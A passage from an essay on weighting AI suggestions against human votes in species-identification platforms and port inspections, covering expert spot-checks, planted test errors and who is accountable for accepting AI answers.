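Lefort and colleagues limited the weight given to Pl@ntNet's AI so that it could not confirm its own answers. But the AI may be more accurate than the voters. In Jain and colleagues' study, letting the majority of workers overrule the AI on every sentence would have lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 80.6%.

A cap makes more sense as a limit on what counts as confirmation. The AI can supply the answer, and in routine cases that answer can stand. But five attempts by one model should count as one vote, and several similar models should count for little more. A person who accepts the AI's suggestion after seeing it shouldn't count as a full second vote either. The AI should get more weight only if it is accurate on an expert-checked sample from the same group of items. Matching earlier labels isn't enough, and each new version of the model should be tested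 again.

### Checking the answers nobody questioned

Experts also need to check some answers that the AI gave confidently and people accepted. Checking 200 random sentences from the 1,638 that Jain and colleagues left to the AI would probably have found about 15 errors. That workload is realistic, since iNaturalist asked some validators to review up to 100 observations each in its third accuracy experiment. The experts should give their own answers before seeing the AI's.

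This takes specialists away from disputed cases to check answers that are mostly right, and they may get bored and approve everything. Planting mistakes is one way to find out. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing an answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known error to see what happens. A port could slip 20 wrong names into an inspector's normal work. If the inspector accepts eight, the port's daily approvals are less reliable than they seem, though the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds. The planted mistakes should come from real cases, because invented ones may be easier to spot, and the port has to remove them before releasing a shipment.

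### Who is responsible?

No specific person is responsible for a Research Grade label. The observer may have trusted the second volunteer to check the name, while the second volunteer trusted the observer because the observer had seen the insect. On iRecord, an appointed verifier makes the decision. An AI system gives everyone something else to rely on, so someone should be responsible for each decision to accept its answer.

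Holding a named person responsible can be unfair, however, if it only provides someone to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter condition, that the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. An inspector who can't tell one weevil from another doesn't meet that condition for the identification. The inspector can reasonably answer for whether the photo shows the snout and whether a doubtful case went to a specialist. The specialist answers for the identifications they confirm or change. The manager who sets the AI confidence level at which a shipment can skip the specialist should answer for the errors that result, and for giving the inspector enough time to look.
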